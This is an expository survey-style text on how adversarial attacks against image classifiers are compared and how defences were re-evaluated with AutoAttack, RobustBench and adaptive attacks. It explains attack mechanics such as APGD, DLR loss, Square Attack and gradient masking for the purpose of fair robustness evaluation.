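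Attacks tested on the same benchmark can still have unequal access. The benchmark's best score-based attack, MCG, its close runner-up, PRGF, and its best label-only attack, CISA, all use source models. Among the score-based attacks that don't, Square Attack is the best random-search method and SignHunter is the best gradient-estimation method. Someone without source models should choose from that group, regardless of the overall ranking. Someone with source models would also want to see results for Hybrid-Square, because the benchmark compares MCG, which uses source models, with plain Square Attack, which doesn't. The original test of ODS-RGF had the same flaw.

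Zheng and colleagues plot success against the query limit for the score-based attacks, but their summary statistics give the average and median number of queries only for images that were attacked successfully. They found that attacks on adversarially trained models need about as many queries as attacks on a standard ResNet-50 but succeed much less often. The query counts may be similar partly because the average excludes images that resisted attack.

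They also measure how hard a model is to attack by dividing the average number of queries by the success rate; a higher value means a harder model. Suppose A and B in the invented example came instead from one attack on two models. The model that fails on 50 images would score 100 / 0.5 = 200, and the one that fails on 90 would score 500 / 0.9 ≈ 556. By this measure, the second model would be harder to attack, although it fails on nearly twice as many images.

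### Equal running time

Transfer attacks mainly use local computation, and researchers usually try to equalise this by giving each attack the same number of iterations. Suya and colleagues argue that this limit matters little to an attacker, who wants the most successes in the time available. An attack whose iterations take half as long as another's can run twice as many in the same time.

One study compared targeted attacks on DenseNet-201, using 100 images, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and four source models. Each attack ran for 100 iterations in one experiment and for 30 minutes per batch of five images in the other. With equal iterations, MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with diverse inputs (DI), did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM, which uses gradient information from different regions of the image. With equal time, MIDI-FGSM did better because it is nearly twice as fast.

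The usual limit of 40 iterations for targeted attacks had also stopped MIDI-FGSM far too early. With enough iterations, its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, and it reached that level in less time than Admix took to run 40 iterations. The test used only 100 images, so the small gap between MIDI-FGSM and SMI-FGSM could be chance, but the 60-point rise is too large to be.

Running an attack for longer doesn't always improve transfer. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, the transfer rate of SMIMI-FGSM (SMI-FGSM with momentum) peaked at around ten iterations, while the loss on the source models kept rising. Zheng and colleagues saw the same early peak that Zhao and colleagues had found in momentum attacks, though smaller steps largely fixed the later decline for three of those attacks. A fair comparison should therefore set a maximum time and let each attack stop earlier.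 The success rate on the source models is a poor guide to when to stop, because in experiments by Suya and colleagues it reached 100% almost immediately, long before the transfer rate stopped rising. The experimenter could instead use separate target models to choose a stopping point for each attack.

The main weakness of comparing attacks at equal running time is that running time depends on the hardware and the code as well as the attack. Suya and colleagues ran one job at a time on one machine to keep their timings consistent, and they acknowledge that running times are hard to standardise across hardware. They also used batches of five so that every attack would fit in the graphics card's memory. Attacks that need less memory could have processed more images at once, so the fixed batch size may have made them look slower than they are. Counting gradient computations avoids these problems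 but misses any other work that an attack does. Reporting both measures, along with the hardware and batch size, lets readers see whether one attack's lead over another depends on the measure.

Running time can also change the ranking of query attacks. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) introduced a label-only attack that fits a statistical model to its past queries to choose the next one. According to the paper, the other attacks tested needed at least 50,000 queries to approach the success rate that this one reached with 1,000. The comparison did not include RayS, an efficient label-only attack that searches for the direction in which the target's decision boundary is closest.

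Suya and colleagues compared the statistical attack with RayS on Inception-v3. The statistical attack had the higher success rate at low query limits, as claimed. At equal running time, RayS had a much higher success rate, because the statistical attack's model becomes slower and needs more memory as queries accumulate. An attacker who pays for each query or fears detection would choose the statistical attack, while one with an encrypted copy of the target on their own machine would choose RayS. When the target returned all its scores, Square Attack outperformed the score-based version of the statistical attack on both queries and running time.

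## AutoAttack's re-test of 49 defended models

A defence's published robust accuracy depends on the attack its designers ran, and by 2020 that attack was usually PGD. Croce and Hein re-tested 49 defended models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Robust accuracy was lower than published for 48 of the models, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13.

### Why PGD became the usual test

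PGD takes little compute and is easy to program, and Mądry and colleagues gave researchers a reason to trust it. When they ran it from different random starting points, the runs reached nearly the same loss, even though their end points were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region. Networks they trained against PGD also resisted the other attacks they tried, and they published these networks and challenged anyone to attack them.

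All of this evidence came from standard and adversarially trained networks. Later defences changed the loss function or the network's layers, and nobody could be sure that PGD would work as well on those models.

Croce and Hein list PGD's fixed step size among its weaknesses, because the best size differs between models. PGD reduced the accuracy of a network by Mustafa and colleagues to 17.0% with steps of ε/10 and to 4.4% with steps of 2ε. On a network by Chan and colleagues, the larger steps made the attack weaker, leaving 9.7% accuracy instead of 1.9%.

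PGD also runs the same way whether it has 50 iterations or 1,000, and it doesn't adjust when the loss stops rising or jumps up and down. The loss levels off after a few iterations unless the steps are extremely small, and such small steps don't improve the final result. An attack reported with 1,000 iterations may therefore be no stronger than one reported with 50.

The remaining weakness is in the loss function that PGD usually maximises, cross-entropy, whose gradient can vanish when the model is very confident.

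### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts the step size during the attack, so the user chooses only the number of iterations. Under L∞, each iteration has two parts:

zₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, y)))

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + 0.75 · (zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25 · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁))

The first line is an ordinary PGD step of size η. The second takes three quarters of that step and adds a quarter of the previous move, which is a form of momentum. Suppose a pixel's original value was 120, the budget is 8, and the last iteration moved the value from 122 to 118. With a positive slope and a step size of 16, the PGD step would reach 134, but clipping stops it at 128. The new value is 118 + 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−4) = 124.5.

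APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the range in which each pixel value may move. With 100 iterations, it checks its progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the gaps between checkpoints shrink from 22 iterations to 6. With 1,000 iterations, each checkpoint comes ten times later.

At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

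- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss so far hasn't improved since then.

Whenever it halves the step size, it also returns to the point with the highest loss so far and continues from there. An invented run with a budget of 8 might begin like this:

| Checkpoint | Steps since the last one | Steps that raised the loss | New best loss? | Step size afterwards |
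|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 13 (59%) | Yes | 16 → 8 |
| 41 | 19 | 15 (79%) | Yes | 8 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 (75%) | No | 8 → 4 |

The last row shows why APGD needs the second condition. A loss that repeats the pattern 5, 6, 7, 8 rises in three steps out of four, so it passes the 75% test, but the attack is cycling without finding a higher loss. The large early steps explore the whole allowed region, and the small later ones refine the best point found. A longer run spends more iterations exploring, so its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher.

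### Cross-entropy and the DLR loss

Before a classifier reports probabilities, it gives each label a raw score called a logit. It turns the logits z into probabilities with pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), and the cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where y is the true label. The gradient of this loss with respect to the image is

−(1 − p_y) · ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ · ∇zᵢ, summing over the wrong labels i

When the model is almost certain of the true label, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so every term in the gradient is close to 0. PGD under L∞ uses only the gradient's sign, so a very small gradient can still move a pixel. But computers store numbers with limited precision and round extremely small ones to zero. When a pixel's gradient is rounded to zero, its sign is also zero and the pixel doesn't move.

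Croce and Hein designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss to avoid this problem:

DLR = −(z_y − highest logit among the wrong labels) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

If a model with three labels outputs logits of 10, 8 and 2 for an image, and the first label is correct, the DLR loss is −(10 − 8) / (10 − 2) = −0.25. A second model that multiplies every logit by 100 assigns the same label to every image, so it has the same adversarial examples.

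| | Logits 10, 8, 2 | Logits 1,000, 800, 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true label | 0.881 | 1, after rounding |
| Weights on the three logit gradients in cross-entropy | −0.1195, 0.1192, 0.0003 | 0, 0, 0, after rounding |
| DLR loss | −0.25 | −200 / 800 = −0.25 |

In the second model, the probability of the runner-up label is about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in standard single precision is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the probability to zero, and PGD with cross-entropy has no gradient to follow. This is gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradients don't help an attacker find them.

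The DLR loss is between −1 and 0 for an image the model classifies correctly and positive for one it gets wrong. Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change it either. The older CW loss, from Carlini and Wagner, is the same difference between logits without the division. It depends on scale, going from −2 to −200 in the example, but it avoids the rounding problem here because it never converts the logits to probabilities.

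A CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, which classifies 81.30% of clean images correctly, shows this effect. Croce and Hein attacked it using cross-entropy with six versions of PGD and with APGD, and its accuracy was 78.94% every time. PGD with the CW loss reduced it to about 40%. In a separate test, they kept cross-entropy but divided the logits by a constant before the attack. Without the division, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits made PGD's estimate of the network's robustness much more accurate.

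They also measured how much the step-size rule and the loss each contribute, using 43 models with L∞ budgets. Every attack used 100 iterations and five restarts. The table gives the average robust accuracy in per cent under APGD and under PGD with momentum and a fixed step size of ε/4, the fixed-step version that most often did best.

| Loss | PGD with fixed steps | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84 | 54.00 |
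| CW | 50.42 | 49.46 |
| DLR | 50.47 | 48.53 |

On average, the choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule. Replacing fixed steps with APGD lowers average robust accuracy by 1 to 2 points, while replacing cross-entropy with CW or DLR lowers it by 4 to 5. CW and DLR have similar averages, but CW has worse failures on individual models, where it leaves accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR does and never more than 5 points lower.

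APGD with cross-entropy beats all six PGD versions on 32 of the 43 models. Most of its defeats are on models where PGD works best with a step size of 2ε. With steps this large, PGD behaves more like a random search partly guided by the gradient, which helps when the defence has made the gradient unreliable.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

APGD still depends on gradients, so AutoAttack adds attacks that work differently.

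| Component | What it searches for | Work per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Any wrong label | 1 run of 100 iterations |
| APGD with targeted DLR | Each of nine wrong labels in turn | 9 runs of 100 iterations |
| Targeted FAB | The smallest change that gives each of nine wrong labels | 9 runs of 100 iterations |
| Square Attack | Any wrong label, using only the model's scores | 5,000 queries |

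The nine target labels are the wrong labels with the highest scores on the original image. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong labels, so all of them are tried. Aiming for a particular label makes transfer attacks much weaker, but it helps here because success with any of the nine counts. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and ImageNet, targeted DLR with nine labels beat untargeted DLR with five restarts on 35 of 36 models. For a network by Kim and Wang, it lowered the robust accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%.

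The targeted form of DLR needs a different denominator. Suppose the attacker wants the model to predict the third-ranked label in the earlier example. If only the numerator changed, the loss would be −(10 − 2) / (10 − 2) = −1, and it would stay there, with zero gradient, as long as the true label ranked first and the target third. The denominator of the targeted loss is therefore the highest logit minus the average of the third- and fourth-highest. With a fourth logit of 0, the loss is −8 / (10 − 1) ≈ −0.89, and it rises as the target's logit increases.

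Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, introduced FAB, which looks for the smallest change that makes the model give a wrong label. At the current image, FAB treats the logits as linear functions and estimates how far away the boundary between the true label c and the target label t is. Under L∞, the estimated distance is

|z_t − z_c| / Σ |∂z_t/∂xᵢ − ∂z_c/∂xᵢ|

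If the logits differ by 2 and the sum in the denominator is 50, the boundary is 0.04 away on the 0–1 scale, or about 10/255. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes the difference to 200 and the sum to 5,000, so the distance stays the same.

FAB finds two points on this estimated boundary, the one nearest the current image and the one nearest the original, then moves to a blend of the two. The second point keeps the search close to the original image. FAB also steps slightly past the boundary, because the linear estimate isn't exact. Once it finds an image that the model mislabels, it goes 10% of the way back towards the original and looks for a smaller change. It has no step size to tune. One run gives the robust accuracy at every budget, since the experimenter only has to check which of the changes are small enough.

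Square Attack compares the target's scores before and after each random change, so gradient masking doesn't affect it. With the schedule from *Square Attack* and AutoAttack's settings, the first squares on a CIFAR-10 image are 29 pixels wide, on an image 32 pixels wide. The attack halves their area after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 queries, and the last squares are 4 pixels wide.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks breaks it. The combined robust accuracy is therefore no higher than the accuracy under the strongest single attack, and it is lower if the other attacks break images that the strongest one missed. On one of the networks by Wang and Zhang (2019), FAB alone leaves 29.10% accuracy and targeted DLR alone leaves 29.73%, while all four attacks together leave 26.93%.

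That improvement of 2.17 points over the best component is the largest among the 49 models, and on most of them it is below 0.3 points. Using several attacks therefore helps mainly because the best attack differs from model to model, and much less because different attacks break different images on the same model.

### Results on the 49 models

The 49 models came from recent defence papers, most of them published at leading conferences. Croce and Hein tested 43 against L∞ attacks and six against L2 attacks, on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They used the designers' own networks when available and retrained the others with the designers' code. They attacked the whole test set, except on ImageNet, where they used 1,000 images.

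The median drop in robust accuracy was about 4 points, and eight models lost more than 30. The 13 models that lost more than 10 points come from ten papers, three of which contributed two models each.

Only the model by Qin and colleagues showed no drop in accuracy, with 52.81% published and 52.84% under AutoAttack. They had tested it with a variant of PGD that used 180 restarts of 200 iterations each, or 36,000 iterations per image. AutoAttack uses at most 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 queries.

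The re-test also changed which defences looked best. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255, Zhang and Xu had published the highest robust accuracy, followed by Wang and Zhang and then Carmon and colleagues, who used extra training data.

| Model | Published (%) | Rank | AutoAttack (%) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7 | 1 | 36.45 | 17 |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9 | 2 | 26.93 | 22 |
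| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5 | 3 | 59.53 | 1 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04 | 17 | 44.04 | 10 |

The network by Mądry and colleagues rises from 17th to 10th because seven newer models that had seemed more robust fall below it. Anyone choosing a defence by its published figure would probably have picked one of the two models that lost more than 30 points.

Targeted DLR was the most reliable component. By itself, it gave a lower accuracy than the published one for 45 of the 49 models, and it was never more than 12 points worse than the best component. Each of the others failed badly on at least one model. In their worst cases, FAB was 59 points behind the best component, and APGD with cross-entropy and Square Attack were each about 89 points behind. (Croce and Hein give 70 points for Square Attack. But on one ensemble in their appendix, it leaves 88.55% accuracy while targeted DLR leaves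 0.01%.)

On MNIST, however, Square Attack was the best component or tied for best on all nine models. On the MNIST network by Mądry and colleagues, both versions of APGD reduced accuracy to 90.57%, while Square Attack reduced it to 88.56%. Their conjecture about PGD covered only attacks that use gradients, so this result doesn't contradict it, but it shows that a network can resist those attacks and still be more vulnerable to others within the same perturbation budget.

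Croce and Hein tested nine more cases in which the defence makes random choices each time it classifies an image. They changed AutoAttack to average over 20 runs of the model and left out FAB, whose examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can make the model classify them correctly again. Robust accuracy was lower than published in all nine cases, by more than 10 points in seven of them. The largest drop was from 47.6% to 9.92%, on a network by Grathwohl and colleagues.

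The re-test has a conflict of interest, because Croce and Hein invented or helped to invent all four of AutoAttack's components. This matters less than it would in a ranking of attacks, because they couldn't have lowered a defence's accuracy by choosing poor settings for it. Each broken image is an adversarial example that the defence's designers can check. The comparison with published figures is slightly uneven because some designers had used only part of the test set, which could explain a difference of one or two percentage points but not 30.

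AutoAttack's result for one MNIST model can also be checked against a proven lower bound. The network, trained by Zhang and colleagues (2020), has a guaranteed robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. The published figure was 96.38%. Most defences have no such bound, and AutoAttack's results for them could be much further from the true values.

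### Three of the re-tested models

Gradients work well on one of these three CIFAR-10 models and fail on the other two, for different reasons. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| | Mądry and colleagues | Pang and colleagues (2020) | Xiao and colleagues (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 87.14 | 93.52 | 79.28 |
| Published robust accuracy | 47.04 | 31.4 | 52.4 |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 44.75 | 89.48 | 39.99 |
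| APGD with targeted DLR | 44.28 | 0.00 | 32.34 |
| Targeted FAB | 44.75 | 0.00 | 79.28 |
| Square Attack | 53.10 | 35.82 | 20.44 |
| AutoAttack | 44.04 | 0.00 | 18.50 |

On the network by Mądry and colleagues, the three gradient attacks give accuracies within half a point of each other, and Square Attack is weaker, as expected from an attack with less access to the model. AutoAttack's result is 3 points below the published 47.04%, but PGD with cross-entropy accounts for most of that difference. It lowers accuracy to 44.81% when run with 100 iterations, five restarts and momentum. The original paper reports 45.8% under 20-step PGD, so the difference may be smaller than 3 points. The PGD test of this defence was slightly too weak, but its conclusion was right.

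Pang and colleagues replaced the loss function used in training. APGD with cross-entropy lowers their network's accuracy by only 4 points, but targeted DLR lowers it to zero at this budget, and the CW loss lowers it almost to zero. A test with cross-entropy alone would have made the network look like the strongest defence in the CIFAR-10 comparison. DLR and CW both work directly with logits, so cross-entropy probably fails because its gradient vanishes.

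Pang and colleagues also trained a version with adversarial examples. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 43.48%, compared with a published 55.0%. The AutoAttack result is close to the 44.04% for the network by Mądry and colleagues, which suggests adversarial training accounts for most of the robustness of Pang and colleagues' version. The comparison is rough because the two networks have different architectures.

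The k-winners-take-all defence by Xiao and colleagues affects gradients differently, by keeping the k largest values in each layer and setting the rest to zero. Suppose a layer with k = 1 has values of 5.0 and 4.9, so its output is (5.0, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the second value to 5.1, the output jumps to (0, 5.1). The gradient before the jump contains no information about the second value, because the layer had set it to zero.

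Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, plotted this network's loss around a clean image and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, even for changes of less than 0.1%. The gradient describes only the current stretch. When they ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40, the loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

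FAB does worst on this model. It estimates the decision boundary from the same local gradients and doesn't break a single image. DLR can't correct gradients that point the wrong way, so targeted DLR still leaves accuracy at 32.34%. Square Attack uses only the model's scores after each change and reduces accuracy to 20.44%.

When a black-box attack beats the gradient attacks on the same model, the gradient attacks must have missed adversarial examples. A designer can use Square Attack as a check for gradient masking that takes little compute. It would also have revealed the problem with cross-entropy on the network by Pang and colleagues, where Square Attack reduces accuracy to 35.82% while APGD with cross-entropy leaves it at 89.48%.

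Xiao and colleagues tested their defence against only one type of black-box attack, transfer from a separately trained copy of the network, which they described as the strongest. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because two networks with the same architecture can still differ greatly internally. They say that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%. The low transfer rates against defended models reported by Djilani and colleagues support this.

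AutoAttack's accuracy estimate of 18.50% is still far too high for this defence. Square Attack reduced the accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images, using 10,000 queries and ten restarts. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 with the same defence and adversarial training. At each step, they averaged the slope of the loss over 20,000 random changes to the image to smooth out the jumps. After 100 steps, the accuracy was 0.16%, compared with a published 50.0%.

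### A minimal test

Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as the minimal test for any new defence, not as "the ultimate adversarial attack", because it gave good results on all the models they tested without any tuning and needed about as much computation as the designers' own evaluations had on average. A fixed test also makes published figures easier to compare, since two papers that both report PGD may have used different step sizes, losses and numbers of restarts.

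The results support this limited claim. AutoAttack would have exposed every one of the 13 large overestimates before publication. But the k-winners-take-all result shows that even a large drop under AutoAttack may not be the whole drop. Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 published defences in the same year, using attacks that they adapted to each one, and argue that nobody can automate this kind of work. (Some defences are beyond what AutoAttack can judge at all.)

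Later papers continued to find large differences between the two tests. Levi and Kontorovich (2023), in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, introduced a defence called DBAT that gives the adversarial examples of each class a separate label. A CIFAR-10 network then learns 20 labels, such as "dog" and "attacked dog", and DBAT treats each pair as one class in its final prediction. Levi and Kontorovich aimed to keep accuracy on clean images high while adding some robustness, and say they weren't trying to match the most robust models.

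They compared DBAT with standard adversarial training and several other methods, including TRADES, which adds a training penalty to push the decision boundary away from the images, and CAT, which chooses a different perturbation size and label for each training image. The PGD test used ten steps of 1/255 within a budget of 8/255.

| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Difference |
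|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBAT | 95.01 | 54.61 | 40.08 | 14.5 |
| Standard adversarial training | 85.10 | 54.46 | 51.52 | 2.9 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 55.56 | 53.08 | 2.5 |
| CAT | 89.61 | 73.38 | 34.78 | 38.6 |

DBAT has 10 points more clean accuracy than standard adversarial training and, when tested with PGD alone, appears no less robust. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy is more than 11 points lower than that of standard adversarial training. Someone who cares most about clean images may still accept that loss, but they couldn't have seen it in the PGD results. Running PGD for longer wouldn't have revealed it either, since DBAT's accuracy was 54.25% after 1,000 steps, almost the same as after ten.

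Levi and Kontorovich attribute the difference to their use of PGD to generate the training examples for the additional labels, which taught the network to recognise what PGD produces. That is plausible, though they didn't test it by generating the training examples with another attack. CAT leads every other defence in their CIFAR-10 comparison by at least 16 points under PGD but comes last under AutoAttack. To explain this, they cite earlier work that found masked gradients in CAT.

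## Defences that AutoAttack cannot judge

RobustBench, the leaderboard from which Djilani and colleagues took their defended models, uses AutoAttack as its standard test but accepts only models that meet three rules. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) designed the rules to exclude defences that make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust. Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence from 2024, breaks one of these rules. On CIFAR-10, one version of the defence had 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but 10.9% under attacks designed for it.

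### RobustBench's entry rules

The first rule is that a model's gradients must generally be nonzero. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying the image. Values of 114, 115 and 116 all become 128, so the slope at 115 is zero and a gradient attack does not change the pixel. Yet lowering the value to 111, well within a budget of 8, changes the rounded value to 96.

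Attacks that don't use gradients can find such changes, but Croce and colleagues consider them weaker than gradient attacks in general. An attacker who knows about the rounding can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which keeps the rounding when computing the model's output but replaces it with a smooth function when computing the gradient. Here the smooth function could return its input unchanged, since a rounded image resembles the original. The right replacement depends on the defence, so BPDA is hard to standardise.

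The second rule excludes randomised models. Their random choices add noise to the gradients and scores that attacks rely on, and make robust accuracy ambiguous. If a model labels an attacked image correctly on 90% of runs, its accuracy on that image is 90% when the attacker gets one try, about 35% (0.9¹⁰) when the attacker gets ten tries and needs only one error, and nearly 100% when the model takes a majority vote over many runs.

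The usual way to attack such models is expectation over transformation (EoT), which averages the gradient over m random runs:

g = (1/m) · Σ ∇ₓL(θ, x, y, rⱼ)

Here rⱼ stands for the model's random choices on run j. The noise in the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so 100 runs reduce it tenfold but take 100 times as much compute as one run. Croce and colleagues note that EoT often works but isn't always enough.

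The third rule excludes models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image, for example by searching for a clean image close to the one they received. To get a gradient, the attacker has to work backwards through every step of that search, which is very difficult or takes an extremely large amount of computation.

DiffPure, the image-cleaning defence in the transfer tests, breaks the second rule because it adds random noise to each image. Its repeated denoising steps also make gradients slow to compute, as an optimisation loop does. A white-box test therefore has to average over the noise and follow the gradient through every denoising step, and a test that skips either is likely to overestimate DiffPure's robustness. Transfer attacks need to do neither. RFA's transferred examples raised DiffPure's error rate to 69.4% at 16/255, so an ideal white-box attack with the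 same perturbation limit would raise it at least that far.

A defence that breaks a rule can still be good. Randomised smoothing, for example, breaks the rule against randomness but provides a probabilistic guarantee of robustness. Croce and colleagues accept that the rules may bias the leaderboard and say they will lift the restrictions if reliable standard tests become available for the excluded defences.

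### How much stronger attacks change the leaderboard

RobustBench lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to its best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced. In April 2026, the top model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard had 73.71% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 93.68% accuracy on clean images. Its designers trained it with 300 million synthetic images. In Croce and Hein's 2020 re-test, the best CIFAR-10 model at the same budget had 59.53% robust accuracy.

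The two figures are identical for 83 of the 99 entries. They differ by less than 0.1 points for another ten, by 0.13 and 0.37 points for two, and by more than 2 points for the remaining four. Three of these four add a component to an existing defended model, so the table below also gives the original model's best known accuracy, in per cent.

| Model | AutoAttack | Best known | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
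| MeanSparse, added to the top model | 75.28 | 73.10 | 73.71 |
| MeanSparse, added to a RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08 | 68.94 | 71.07 |
| Stable neural ODE | 71.28 | 64.20 | 66.56 |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50 | 7.40 | – |

Under AutoAttack alone, each addition seems to improve the original model by 1 to 5 points, and MeanSparse would be first on the leaderboard. Under stronger attacks, all three modified models are less robust than the originals. On CIFAR-100, MeanSparse also falls from 44.78% under AutoAttack to 42.25% under stronger attacks, just below the 42.66% of the model it modifies. The original models may not have faced equally strong attacks, so the effect of the additions is uncertain, but the gains under AutoAttack are not good evidence of an improvement.

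MeanSparse sparsifies a network's inner features around their mean. This probably flattens some gradients, as rounding does, since the lower figures come from APGD with BPDA. For the neural ODE model, the lower figure comes from adding a transfer attack that uses the original model as its source. AutoAttack had full access to the modified model but still missed adversarial examples that the transfer attack found using the original model's gradients.

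In May 2026, a Swin-L network ranked first in the ImageNet table of downloadable models that Croce and colleagues maintain, with 59.68% robust accuracy at 4/255. Another Swin-L was second, with 59.56%. The table gives only one robust accuracy per model, so it doesn't show how much the figures have changed under stronger attacks. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) claims that its vision transformer beats the previous L∞ record under AutoAttack by 11.4 points, but that model isn't in the table.

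### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, without adversarial training. Light adversarial training raised these figures to 78% and 51%. In April 2026, the best model on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard still had only 42.66%.

The defence starts from an ordinary ResNet-152 and replaces its input with four copies of the image, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels. It adds random noise to each copy, shifts it by up to 3 pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and colour. It also attaches a simple classifier to each of several inner layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that when an attack makes a network mistake a dog for a car, the inner layers still mostly respond as they would to a dog.

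A method called CrossMax then combines the layers' answers. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so that no layer can dominate by using large numbers. It then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers. The final score for each class is the third-highest value that any layer gives it. In this invented example, an attack has fooled only layer 4:

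| | Dog | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Layer 3 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Layer 4 | 0 | 1 | 30 |
| Ordinary average | 4.5 | 2.5 | 8.25 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −4 | −5 |

One extreme score makes the average give the wrong answer, while CrossMax still gives "dog". But with CrossMax, an attacker's progress may not show in the score. If the attack raises layer 2's score for "car" from 1 to 2, the average for "car" rises by 0.25, but the CrossMax score stays at −5 because it comes from layer 1. For a slightly different image, the CrossMax score might come from layer 3, and the gradient would suddenly depend on that layer instead. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this switching between layers to hinder attackers.

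Fort and Lakshminarayanan's other main evidence was that attacks on the model produce recognisable pictures. An attack that starts from a blank image and targets the class "cat", with no limit on the size of the perturbation, produces an image with the features of a cat. Earlier robust models had shown similar behaviour, and they proposed that a model whose adversarial examples usually make sense to people will also be robust.

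### Why AutoAttack overestimated its robustness

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) re-tested the defence using its public training code. The larger models behind some of the original figures weren't public, so the re-test starts from lower accuracy on CIFAR-10. Each figure in the table is the average accuracy, in per cent, over ten runs on 100 test images with a budget of 8/255. The four PGD rows are cumulative.

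| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| + examples crafted without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| + EoT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| + more computation and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of the PGD and APGD attacks | 10.9 | 13.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the largest single drop comes from removing CrossMax. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary average, generated adversarial examples against that version, and tested them on the complete defence. This transfer attack, whose source and target share the same weights, beat an attack on the target's own gradients because progress in any layer shifts the average in the attacker's favour.

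Randomness was the other obstacle. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image along two directions, one of them leading to an adversarial example. The surface had extremely large spikes when the random choices were switched on. Fixing those choices made it much smoother, and averaging over many runs removed most of the spikes.

The separate APGD attack also used EoT and the version without CrossMax. It started with a limit of three times the allowed budget, then lowered the limit to twice the budget and finally to the budget itself. APGD has this option, but it is off by default.

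Extra computation may explain part of the gap between AutoAttack and the adaptive attacks. The strongest PGD attack used up to 400 steps and up to 100 random runs per step, or as many as 40,000 gradient computations per image, compared with at most 1,900 gradient iterations in standard AutoAttack. But it is unlikely to explain the 21-point drop after removing CrossMax, because that change does not itself require more gradients. With only 100 images, the sampling error on the final CIFAR-10 figure is about 6 points either way, which is small compared with the 51-point gap.

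Zhang and colleagues report a success rate on CIFAR-100 of 52% for AutoAttack and over 85% for their adaptive attack. Both figures include the 36% of images that the model misclassifies without an attack. Of the images it classifies correctly, AutoAttack succeeds on about a quarter and the adaptive attack on nearly four-fifths. The difference between the attacks is therefore larger than in the published success rates.

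The re-test also weakens the argument that recognisable pictures indicate robustness. Many robust models have gradients that make sense to people, but so do this model and an earlier defence, ME-Net, which both have little robustness. The researchers who ran the re-test and documented AutoAttack's failure included its inventors, Croce and Hein.

### A bug in the first re-test

The first version of the re-test reported accuracy close to zero, but its attack had exceeded the 8/255 limit. The code ran PGD for up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the limit from the previous round's output instead of the original image. A pixel value of 100 could therefore reach 108 in the first round and 116 in the second.

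Fort (2025) found the error while trying to reproduce the attack, as he describes in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The largest change was 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four, and it could reach 160/255 after 20. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake and corrected their results. In the new version, one script saves the final images and a separate one checks them against the original images and the original defence.

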